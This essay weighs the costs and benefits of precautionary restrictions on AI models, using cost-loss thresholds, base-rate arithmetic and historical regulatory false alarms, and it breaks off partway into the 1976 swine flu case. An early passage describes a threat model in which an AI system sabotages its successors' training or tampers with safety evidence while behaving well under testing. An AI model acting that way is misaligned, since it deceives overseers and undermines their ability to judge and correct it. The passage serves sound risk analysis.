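# The costs of false alarms when AI is restricted without evidence of misbehavior

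## What is a false alarm when the AI system has done nothing wrong?

Developers and governments sometimes place precautionary restrictions on an AI system because of what it can do, before it has harmed anyone. A company may hold a new model back, put filters around it, or sell it only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Drug regulators apply the same principle when they keep every new medicine off the market until trials have gone well. A restriction may prevent a disaster if the danger is real, but if there was no danger, it was a false alarm, and people went without something useful and got nothing in return. It is often hard to tell whether the danger was real, even years later, and this complicates every attempt to count the costs.

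### Why act before any harm

Most software developers release a product, watch for problems and fix what breaks. This works as long as the first failures are small and reversible, but it isn't safe to assume either about failures of the most capable AI models.

Suppose a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. It could do this without malfunctioning, just by answering the user's questions correctly, and the first firm proof of the danger would be an outbreak. If the developer had let anyone download the model's parameters, it could not recall them afterwards.

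A different worry is that an AI system might pursue aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the voluntary safety rules of the company that makes the Claude models, covers systems that a developer relies on heavily for its own work. Such a system might tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe. Anthropic notes in the policy that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody noticed. Good behavior in tests is weak evidence of safety here, because a system with harmful aims would also have reason to behave well.

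This argument proves too much, because if a clean record may be a trick, no record can ever clear a system and every restriction becomes permanent. The usual response is to judge a system by its ability instead of its conduct. A model that cannot carry out a long plan unaided would be bad at sabotage whatever its aims, and Anthropic expects that early arguments for a system's safety may rely heavily on limits like that. Those limits become less reassuring as models improve, which is the reason for capability triggers, rules that restrict a system once it reaches a stated level of ability, whether or not it has misbehaved.

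### Companies already act without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They combine tighter security around the model's parameters with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic had designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related test tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic also wanted the protections working before it needed them, and it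 kept open the option of switching them off.

OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, its level for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI therefore turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could give such help. It used the same reasoning for the thinking version of GPT-5.

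In November 2026 Anthropic declared a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research met, based on a forecast. Under the company's July 2026 policy, one way to meet the threshold is for it to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, with automated research as a plausible cause. Doubling means two ordinary years of progress in one. If an ordinary year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the share prospectus that Anthropic amended on November 10, in which the company declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base the decision on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was unsure.

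It makes sense to count expectations because, as Zinner points out, the research behind faster progress is already over by the time a benchmark trend shows it. But outsiders can hardly check a forecast, and here even whether past progress had met the threshold was a close call. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, against the 2 that the rule requires, while most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards "not yet".

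### From extra safeguards to a halt

Restrictions vary enormously in how severe they are and whom they affect. The mildest are safeguards that customers never notice. For example, the ASL-3 package limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems and requires two people to authorize certain actions. Nearly all of the burden falls on the company, through extra engineering and slower work.

False alarms from filters affect users. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass requests on some topics to a weaker model, an arrangement known as fallback. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its cautious settings would catch some harmless requests, and reported that the safeguards activated, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most people may rarely trigger them, but a virologist or a security engineer can expect to do so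 much more often.

The phrase "false positive" has a narrower meaning for filters than for restrictions as a whole. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, uses it only for blocked uses that the classifier is not intended to block. The company says it also blocks some benign uses deliberately, to leave a safety margin, so a harmless request inside that margin does not count as an error. But a filter that blocks only what it is intended to block is still a false alarm if the model could not have helped anyone build a weapon.

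A staged release gives a model first to a few chosen users and widens access later. Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for its successor. Staged release hurts those who don't yet have access, probably small teams with no track record most of all, and the developer loses some sales.

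When a model is withdrawn, customers who already use it have to rebuild their work around another, and the developer loses revenue and some of its reputation for reliability. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models on US government orders, and OpenAI limited a new model after a government review, as Iran Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review* reported.

A halt to development harms the widest group of people, including the developer, its investors and everyone who would have used what the unbuilt system made possible, such as patients waiting for a treatment. Those would-be users never learn what they lost. Anthropic once promised to stop training if its models reached a certain threshold and it could not be certain they were safe, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. One executive explained that such promises made no sense while competitors were "blazing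 ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The company's chief executive now wants development to slow down but still calls a stop infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

This ranking is rough. A two-week delay to a release costs less than a filter that obstructs biologists for years.

### Four outcomes, and two different complaints

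Someone restricts a system or leaves it alone, and the system either was dangerous or was not. That gives four outcomes.

| | The system was dangerous | The system was not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Someone restricted it | Justified restriction: less harm, or none | False alarm: lost benefits and nothing gained |
| Nobody restricted it | Missed alarm: harm, perhaps beyond repair | Sound release: benefits without harm |

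A restriction can respond to a real danger and still be much stricter than the danger warrants. Danger is also a matter of chance. If a model has a one-in-a-hundred risk of contributing to a catastrophe during its lifetime, an unrestricted release would pass without incident ninety-nine times out of a hundred, even though the risk was real each time. A year without incident after an unfiltered release therefore does not prove that a filter would have been a false alarm.

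Critics of a restriction may be saying that it proved unnecessary, which depends on facts that come out later, or that it was foolish, which depends on what the decision-makers knew or could easily have found out at the time. Suppose testers give each of twenty models a 5% chance of offering real help to weapon makers, and the developer restricts all twenty. On average, nineteen of those restrictions will prove unnecessary. The policy may still be sensible if leaving one such model unrestricted would do more damage than nineteen needless restrictions. That depends on whether 5% is above the action threshold, the probability of harm above which restricting a model does less damage, on average, than not restricting it.

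Conversely, an official who bans a model because of a rumor has made a bad decision, even if the ban turns out to be right. A restriction that was justified at first can also become unjustified if the people in charge keep it after the evidence has turned against it.

### When a restriction counts as a false alarm

Environmental and health regulators have argued about false alarms for decades, and researchers in that field have written down a usable test. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a series on early warnings from the European Environment Agency, define a regulatory false positive by two conditions:

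1. Regulators suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it.
2. Later scientific evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose the risk they had suspected.

"High confidence" means 67–95% on the UN climate panel's scale. Bans, labeling rules and other restrictions count as measures, but a decision to study the matter further does not. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first proposed the definition in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* and found that only four of 88 supposed false alarms met it.

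The first condition, read strictly, excludes most of the AI cases above, because Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their own products. Hansen and Tickner knew that companies also give up activities for their own reasons, such as fear of liability, but left those cases out because their subject was government regulation. For AI it makes sense to widen the condition to anyone with the power to restrict, since a biologist blocked by a filter loses the same amount of work whether a company or a government wanted the filter.

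The second condition is much harder to meet. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, but that does not show that it could not. Hansen and Tickner classify such cases as "the jury is still out" and warn against treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. To meet the condition for an AI model, someone would have to show, for instance, that novices with the unfiltered model got no further in relevant laboratory work than novices with a search engine. Even that might not be enough. OpenAI cautions that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or additional training may bring out more. Anthropic reports that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine the model's status. By the time anyone could finish the work, a newer model has often replaced the one being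 tested, and presumably few people are still interested in the result.

Claude Opus 4 is an example. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that a much later model, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. That is a fair argument for having built the protections early, but it doesn't settle whether Opus 4 needed them sixteen months before.

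The test is also lopsided when applied to AI, because suspicion was enough to start these restrictions but calling one a mistake requires high confidence. It will therefore find few false alarms, however many there were. Hansen and Tickner defend this bar by arguing that regulators often want similarly strong evidence before they act at all, but Anthropic and OpenAI acted without it. A fair count would report the undecided cases separately.

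### Why the verdict may never come

Waiting does not always show whether a restriction was needed, because a restriction that works removes the evidence that it was needed. No poisoning would have occurred in 2025 whether Anthropic's classifiers stopped a would-be poisoner, no such person existed, or Opus 4 could not have helped one.

The Year 2000 computer bug is the familiar example. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many programs would have confused 2000 with 1900. People feared failures in banks, hospitals, power grids and aircraft. Governments spent billions on repairs, a UN-backed center tracked each country's readiness, and Russia and the United States worked together to keep a glitch in their warning systems from setting off a nuclear launch. Very little happened when January 1, 2000 came.

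Some people concluded that the Y2K effort had been an expensive panic, since countries that prepared much less came through about as well. Others reply that little happened because programmers had spent years finding and correcting the faulty code, and that the less prepared countries either ran software that others had already repaired or had fewer computers to fail. The second view is stronger on the central point, because programmers could demonstrate the defect by setting a computer's clock forward and watching the program go wrong, and could then fix it. So the alarm as a whole was not false, but the quiet New Year doesn't show how much of the spending was necessary.

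AI developers have partial substitutes for the Year 2000 test of setting a computer's clock forward. They can test a model with its safeguards off, compare it with similar models that circulate without filters, or study the traffic that their filters catch. Anthropic runs slower monitoring after the fact, partly to estimate how often its classifiers block legitimate content. But a blocked request shows only that somebody asked, and the developer never finds out whether the answer would have worked. There is also no set date, as there was for the Year 2000 bug, on which the fear that a model might help someone build a weapon will either come true or not, so people can keep disagreeing about its filters for as long as the filters stay on.

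## How many false alarms is one prevented disaster worth?

It may never become clear whether a restriction was necessary, so whoever imposes it has to decide based on how likely harm is. Weather forecasters have long had a rule for this kind of choice, which compares the cost of precautions with the loss that bad weather would cause. The rule also works for AI if it is adjusted for the fact that restricting an AI system usually prevents only part of the harm.

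### The action threshold

The rule needs four quantities:

- C is the cost of restricting the system. It covers lost sales, blocked research and anything else people give up, including some of their willingness to believe the next warning.
- L is the loss if the system is dangerous and nobody restricts it.
- p is the probability that the system is dangerous.
- e is the share of the loss that the restriction averts, from 0 for a useless restriction to 1 for a perfect one.

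If nobody restricts the system, the average loss over many such cases is pL. If someone does restrict it, they pay C whatever happens, and the part of the loss that gets past the restriction still costs p(1 − e)L on average. Restricting is cheaper when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

This simplifies to p·e·L > C. The action threshold for p is therefore C/(e·L).

Suppose a restriction works perfectly (e = 1) and the disaster would cost 100 times as much as the restriction. The threshold is then 1%. If a developer restricts 100 models that each have a 1% chance of being dangerous, the restrictions cost 100C and prevent, on average, one disaster that would have cost 100C. The developer breaks even despite 99 false alarms. If each model had a 2% chance of being dangerous, the restrictions would prevent two disasters on average, for a net gain of 100C despite 98 false alarms.

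Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, makes the same argument about wolves in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a warning for nothing, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. The boy in the fable lied, but people now use "crying wolf" for honest warnings that come to nothing. It makes sense to warn of terrible events while they are still unlikely, so most good warnings of this kind won't come true.

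Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assign dollar values to the losses in the fable. Answering a call costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, and a wolf that kills three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore call out whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, even if as many as nine calls in ten are false. If those prices are right, the villagers stopped coming far too soon, when about two-thirds of the calls had been false.

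Randolph Nesse, who studies the evolution of disease, calls this the smoke detector principle and uses it to explain why bodies overreact. In *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018), he imagines someone who hears a noise that could be a lion. If running away uses 100 calories and being caught is as bad as losing 10,000, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Panic, vomiting and fever may seem excessive on most occasions for the same reason. Johnson (2013) explains that engineers deliberately make smoke alarms sensitive enough to react to burnt toast, because the device can have trouble distinguishing toast smoke from the smoke of a house fire, and missing a fire would be far worse than a false alarm.

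These examples make false alarms look more acceptable than they often are. Getting up to silence a smoke alarm takes a minute, whereas a halt to AI development could delay a medicine for years. If the disaster would do only five times as much harm as the restriction, the threshold is 20%, and restrictions are worthwhile only if there are at most four false alarms for each real one.

Small losses also add up. Many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. Nesse suspects, in an earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, that towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. A filter on a popular AI model is similar because each wrongly blocked request is a small loss, but the model may receive an enormous number of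 requests.

Ninety-nine to one is also the limit for a single borderline alarm, but it would be a poor record for a whole series, because most alarms should come at probabilities above the threshold. If half come at 1% and half at 21%, then on average 11% are real and 89% are false. Roulston and Smith point out that nobody can work out the expected share of false weather warnings from the threshold alone. If 99% of the alarms in a long series were false, the series only broke even, and unless every alarm was exactly on the borderline, some should not have gone out.

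The rule also adds up everyone's losses, which hides disagreements over who bears them. A commenter on Grace's post points out that the shepherd may lose 100 times as much from a wolf attack as from giving a warning, while his neighbors may lose only ten times as much from an attack as from responding. He therefore wants to call them when the chance of a wolf is 1%, and they want to stay in bed until it reaches 10%. An AI developer that fears being blamed for an attack and a biologist whose work its filter interrupts could disagree in the same way, even if they agreed on every probability.

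### A weak restriction needs a likelier danger

If a restriction averts only a tenth of the loss, the disaster must be ten times as likely for the restriction to be worth its cost. In the example with L = 100C, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%, and the developer should accept at most nine false alarms for each real one. People who argue over whether a model is dangerous often skip the question of how much loss a restriction would avert. A filter on one company's model may avert very little if a determined attacker can use another model instead.

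The same danger can therefore justify one restriction and not another. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100 units. A filter causes a loss of 1 unit and averts 30% of the loss from the disaster, while a halt causes a loss of 20 units and averts 90%. The filter is worth having if the probability of disaster is above 3.3%, and the halt is better than nothing if it is above 22%.

When the filter is also available, the halt has to be better than the filter as well as better than doing nothing. At a probability of 25%, both measures are better than doing nothing, but the filter saves 6.5 units on balance and the halt only 2.5. The halt costs 19 units more than the filter and averts an additional 60% of the loss, so it is the better choice only when the probability is above about 32%. Comparing a drastic measure only with doing nothing makes the probability needed to justify it seem too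 low.

### Why good tests still produce mostly false alarms

So far we have assumed that p is known. In practice, developers estimate it by testing, and when danger is rare, even a good test's alarms are mostly false.

Suppose 2% of models are dangerous (the base rate), and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Of the 116 alarms, 18, or about 15.5%, are real. Critics and defenders of the test could both make a fair case, since about five in six alarms are false but the test catches nine in ten dangerous models.

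Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on the threshold, which is 1% at L = 100C. A flagged model has a 15.5% chance of being dangerous, well above that threshold. Only two of the 884 unflagged models are dangerous, about 0.2%, so the developer can leave those unrestricted. Without the test, every model would have a 2% chance of being dangerous, and the developer would have reason to restrict all 1,000. Although most of its alarms are false, the test therefore prevents 884 restrictions, all but two of them unnecessary.

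The developer could also make the test more sensitive. Suppose it then catches 99% of dangerous models but flags 40% of harmless ones. The table shows the total costs for 1,000 models, assuming that restrictions work perfectly.

| Policy | Alarms | Dangerous models missed | Total cost if L = 5C | Total cost if L = 100C | Total cost if L = 1,000C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict none | 0 | 20 | 100C | 2,000C | 20,000C |
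| Restrict what the first test flags | 116 | 2 | 126C | 316C | 2,116C |
| Restrict what the more sensitive test flags | 412 | 0.2 | 413C | 432C | 612C |
| Restrict all | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000C | 1,000C | 1,000C |

If a disaster is only five times as bad as a restriction, the developer does best to ignore both tests. At 100 times, the first test is best, and at 1,000 times, the second, more sensitive test is best. Moving from the first test to the second catches 1.8 more dangerous models on average but raises 296 more alarms, or about 164 for each additional dangerous model caught. That is worth it only if a disaster is more than 164 times as bad as a restriction.

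A more accurate test improves this trade-off, but most alarms can still be false. Nesse worked through a case in which a tenth of the signals an animal notices come from real danger, and missing one does 1,000 times as much harm as responding needlessly. An animal with a moderately good sense for danger does best with a threshold at which it responds to 99.96% of real threats and 89% of its responses are false alarms. If dangerous and harmless signals looked twice as different to the animal, 65% of its responses would still be false alarms.

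For AI, the numbers in such a calculation are mostly guesses. Testers can measure how often a model completes a task, but nobody knows what share of new models is dangerous, and the result depends heavily on that share. If it were 0.2% instead of 2%, fewer than 2% of the first test's alarms would be real.

### Precaution and innovation

People debating AI rules often pit the precautionary principle, which favors acting before there is proof of harm, against an innovation principle, under which regulators should consider what their rules would prevent people from building. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), Kim Kaivanto of Lancaster University argues that the two are compatible in their weak forms, and that both then require regulators to consider the harm of wrongly blocking a technology as well as the harm of wrongly allowing it.

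The standard weak form of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A regulator can't judge whether a measure is cost-effective without listing its costs, including the cost of a false alarm. Industry groups began promoting the innovation principle in the European Union in 2013. Under its weak form, regulators should fully assess the effect on innovation. Some critics see the principle as a way for lobbyists to neutralize precaution. Kaivanto replies that, read conservatively, the wording only requires regulators to complete the same list of costs.

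The stronger forms of the two positions conflict. One version of the precautionary principle would prohibit an activity until scientists show that the feared damage will not occur. Taken literally, this demands certainty, which is more than a criminal conviction requires. At the other extreme, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in a 2019 report that speculative worries about AI should not hold back concrete benefits. Each position in effect treats one kind of error as infinitely bad, so no evidence about the other kind could change the decision.

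Kaivanto's model has three zones. When the expected loss from missed alarms is vastly greater than that from false alarms, the regulator should restrict the technology at once, because no realistic test result would change the decision. When the expected loss from false alarms is vastly greater, the regulator should allow the technology at once for the same reason. In between, evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should watch and wait. A serious risk doesn't by itself put a technology in the first zone.

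The middle zone shrinks as the evidence becomes less informative, and it disappears for people who don't trust the evidence at all. They can rely only on their prior beliefs about the costs, and a slight difference in those beliefs can lead one group to demand a ban and another to demand no rules. Kaivanto suggests that this explains polarization over AI, which seems plausible, though the model only shows that it could happen.

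The main weakness of this approach, which Kaivanto admits, is that interest groups will dispute every number in it. It is especially difficult to apply to general-purpose AI models because they have so many possible uses, good and bad, that nobody can list the consequences of the errors. The approach is still useful for spotting what an argument has left out, such as how a ban would affect patients or how a release would affect people who never chose to use the product.

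### When nobody knows the probability

The rule is of little use if p is unknowable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this is true of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, but AI has caused no past extinctions. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves personal judgment, which they regard as guesswork.

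Guesses about the chance of extinction from AI vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting other events, was 0.38%. A restriction with an action threshold of 1% would be justified under the median expert's estimate but not under the median superforecaster's.

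A forecaster's good track record can't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never reports a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster does worse than one who reports every probability truthfully. They add that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a reason they could accept, and that an expert's hunch is not enough.

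The legal scholar Matthew Tokson disagrees, arguing in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that governments have acted on pandemics and climate change without exact probabilities, and that waiting for them could mean acting too late. Where a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson favors maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson also thinks the risk estimates rest on more evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. Forecasters can look at how AI has overtaken people in narrow fields, how often AI systems have pursued the wrong goal, and what happened to species that met a more capable one.

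Maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is, which is a serious problem. In the example with L = 100C and a perfect restriction, the worst case is a loss of 100C without the restriction and C with it, so maximin favors restricting even if the probability of disaster is one in a million. That would mean 999,999 false alarms for each disaster prevented. Tokson avoids this by requiring the risk to be nontrivial, but deciding which risks are trivial requires at least a rough estimate of their probability. Tokson also accepts that regulation could be wrong if the benefits it blocks probably outweigh the harms, which brings back the comparison that maximin was supposed to replace. Restrictions can also have terrible worst cases, such as delaying a tool that would have stopped a pandemic.

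*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives what seems a better reason for acting on thin evidence. When a failure can spread between connected systems, the damage from delay may multiply, while the burden of early safeguards often just adds up. This could apply to an AI fault in a power grid, but probably not to an isolated chatbot's mistakes. This is still a cost-benefit argument, and it supports precaution only where harm is likely to spread.

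Unreliable estimates of p can also still be useful, because the rule depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. A precaution with a threshold of 0.1% passes on the median estimate of either group in the tournament. One with a threshold of 20% fails on both medians, and also on 12%, the top of the experts' middle range. The disagreement between the groups matters for restrictions with thresholds in between. These are estimates of the chance of extinction over most of a century, so they are a poor guide to the risk from any single model, but the method works with any range of estimates.

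Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion. They want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also do some good if the risk is high, which seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies most strongly to forecasts of extinction, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. Testers can at least partly determine by experiment whether a model helps a novice make a known poison.

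### Can a large enough loss justify any restriction?

As L grows, the threshold C/(e·L) falls towards zero. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, which makes L so large that almost any restriction is justified at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. They add that the problem remains even without counting future generations, because with billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk would already support measures as drastic as stopping AI development.

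Kaivanto rules out infinite losses because nobody can trade them off against anything else. Someone who expects AI to cure every disease could also call the loss from delaying it infinite, and then the rule gives no answer. But a very large finite L has almost the same effect as an infinite one, so objecting only to infinite losses is not enough.

It helps more to count the dangers that a restriction creates. When governments phased out the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, Kaivanto notes, some of the replacements proved toxic to laboratory animals and many contributed to global warming. Suppose an AI restriction averts some risk of catastrophe but adds a probability r of an equally bad one by another route, perhaps by handing the lead to a more reckless developer. The condition for restricting becomes

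(p·e − r)L > C

If the risk a restriction adds (r) is larger than the risk it removes (p·e), no value of L can justify the restriction, and a larger L makes the net harm greater. For example, a restriction that averts a tenth of a 1% risk reduces the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If it adds 0.2 points elsewhere, it does more harm than good even if the whole future is at stake.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that many drastic restrictions are like this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could make things much worse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a policy of keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands depends on a single chokepoint, so a society that relies on it will be unprepared if someone finds a cheap way to train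 powerful models. That could well happen, but they can't measure r any better than others can measure p, so if extinction forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions raise the risk.

They also argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification when something less restrictive would work, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping hospitals fix their software. Under the rule, only the loss that remains after those measures counts. If screening already averts 80% of a loss of 100C, a perfect filter can avert only the remaining 20C, and its threshold rises from 1% to 5%. However, this reasoning applies only to defenses that exist, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe governments' investment in them as underwhelming.

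Another common reply is to ignore any risk below some tiny probability. Kaivanto considers a fixed cut-off a mistake, because a probability means little until it is multiplied by what is at stake. Ignoring small risks can also mean ignoring a large total risk. If a thousand decisions each carry an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

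None of these replies works against someone who accepts an enormous L and thinks a restriction lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by one in a million. The rule then favors the restriction, and no test or forecast is precise enough to show whether the restriction lowers the chance by that much or slightly raises it.

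## How often have precautionary restrictions proved unnecessary?

Weighing costs against losses can show how many false alarms are tolerable, but only the historical record can show how many occur. Nobody has compiled that record for AI. The fullest one from another field is the review of health and environmental rules, in which only four of 88 supposed false alarms qualified. This is not a false-alarm rate for precautionary rules, because all 88 cases were already supposed to be false alarms. A rate for AI would be even harder to produce, as the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 illustrates.

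### Eighty-eight alleged mistakes

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which governments had failed to act on early warnings. Its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, but received none that they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner later searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. The majority came from a few works, mostly by critics of regulation.

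For each case they checked what regulators had done and what scientists had since concluded. They went first to reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national agencies and academies, and to individual studies only where no such review existed. If expert panels disagreed and there was no good explanation for the disagreement, the case did not count as a false alarm. A few dissenting scientists were not enough to disqualify one. Their full list breaks down like this:

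| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| There was an alarm, but no regulation followed | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
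| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Acid rain is a good example of a supposed false alarm where the accusation proved wrong. Two books from the 1990s had dismissed it as little or no threat to American forests. In 1996 a federal research program reported that most forests were unharmed so far, but that acid rain had damaged some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains.

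The four accepted cases have little in common, as three of them show. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided that more corn should be planted because it expected a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the harvest again. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather was different. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 it required a warning label on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think the mechanism does not apply to people.

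Food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects, is the only one of these cases in which regulators kept a useful technology off the market. US regulators approved it for canned bacon in 1963 and withdrew the approval in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no further foods until the 1980s. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe. US regulators then reviewed more than 400 animal studies and found only five good enough to support that conclusion on their own. It took well over a decade to establish that the alarm was false, even though toxicologists had standard tests and the technology stayed much the same, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

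### What the count leaves out

The 88 cases come from complaints about regulation. Critics presumably picked the worst examples they could find, so false alarms may be rarer among precautionary rules in general. But the list also misses needless rules that nobody noticed and wrote about, and people are unlikely to notice that a rule was needless if it stopped a product before anyone had used it.

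The total also depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. If scientists cleared all of them, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41% of the list. If we count only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm.

Hansen and Tickner also leave out restrictions that no regulator imposed. They list Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, as an alarm without regulation. Its manufacturer took it off the American market in 1983 while facing lawsuits that claimed it caused birth defects. Later research did not support that claim, and the same combination of ingredients returned under another name after thirty years. Pregnant women went without the drug just as they would have under a government ban.

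Hansen and Tickner don't always apply their categories consistently. They don't count nuclear power as a false alarm, because its defenders considered accidents and radiation but neglected waste and cost. Yet they count food irradiation as one, while conceding that nobody has ruled out risks to the workers who carry it out. A stricter reading would reduce their count of false alarms from four to three.

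Critics of regulation count differently. Lieberman and Kwon, whose 1998 collection of "unfounded health scares" supplied many of the cases, included scares that had led to no regulation at all. John Graham counts the long pause in building American nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which he blames for leaving the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the pause was never official and was mainly due to money. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident, power companies had already deferred 122 of 191 planned plants. This is good evidence against the claim that fear alone stopped nuclear power, but it doesn't show that the fear was justified or harmless.

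The chapter favors precaution and appeared in a series about warnings that governments had missed. It concludes that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, and suggests that some industry groups allege over-regulation as a deliberate strategy. It helpfully includes the whole list of cases so that others can sort them again, and accepts that other researchers might get a different total. The analysis gives convincing reason not to take lists of regulatory blunders at face value, since about a third of the cases on this one were real dangers, but it is much weaker as evidence that precaution rarely goes wrong.

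Another reason not to apply the result to AI is that regulators had to gather more evidence before acting. Hansen and Tickner point out that regulators in the US and Europe face court challenges, cost-benefit requirements and slow procedures before they can restrict anything. Agencies under these constraints will raise few false alarms but miss more real dangers. AI companies and officials have acted on suspicion, in one case within about a day, and should expect more false alarms.

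### The flu that never came

Of the four accepted cases, the 1976 swine flu program took the least time to prove unnecessary, because a single winter without an epidemic was enough. It also did the most direct harm.

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one of them died after a forced march. The cause was a new strain of flu resembling the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–1919. Experts had several reasons to take it seriously:

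- New strains tended to appear in a few people at the end of one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next.
- The US had suffered epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which fitted a theory that they came every eleven years.
- Another theory held that severe strains came back after sixty or seventy years.
- As far as anyone knew, no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic following.

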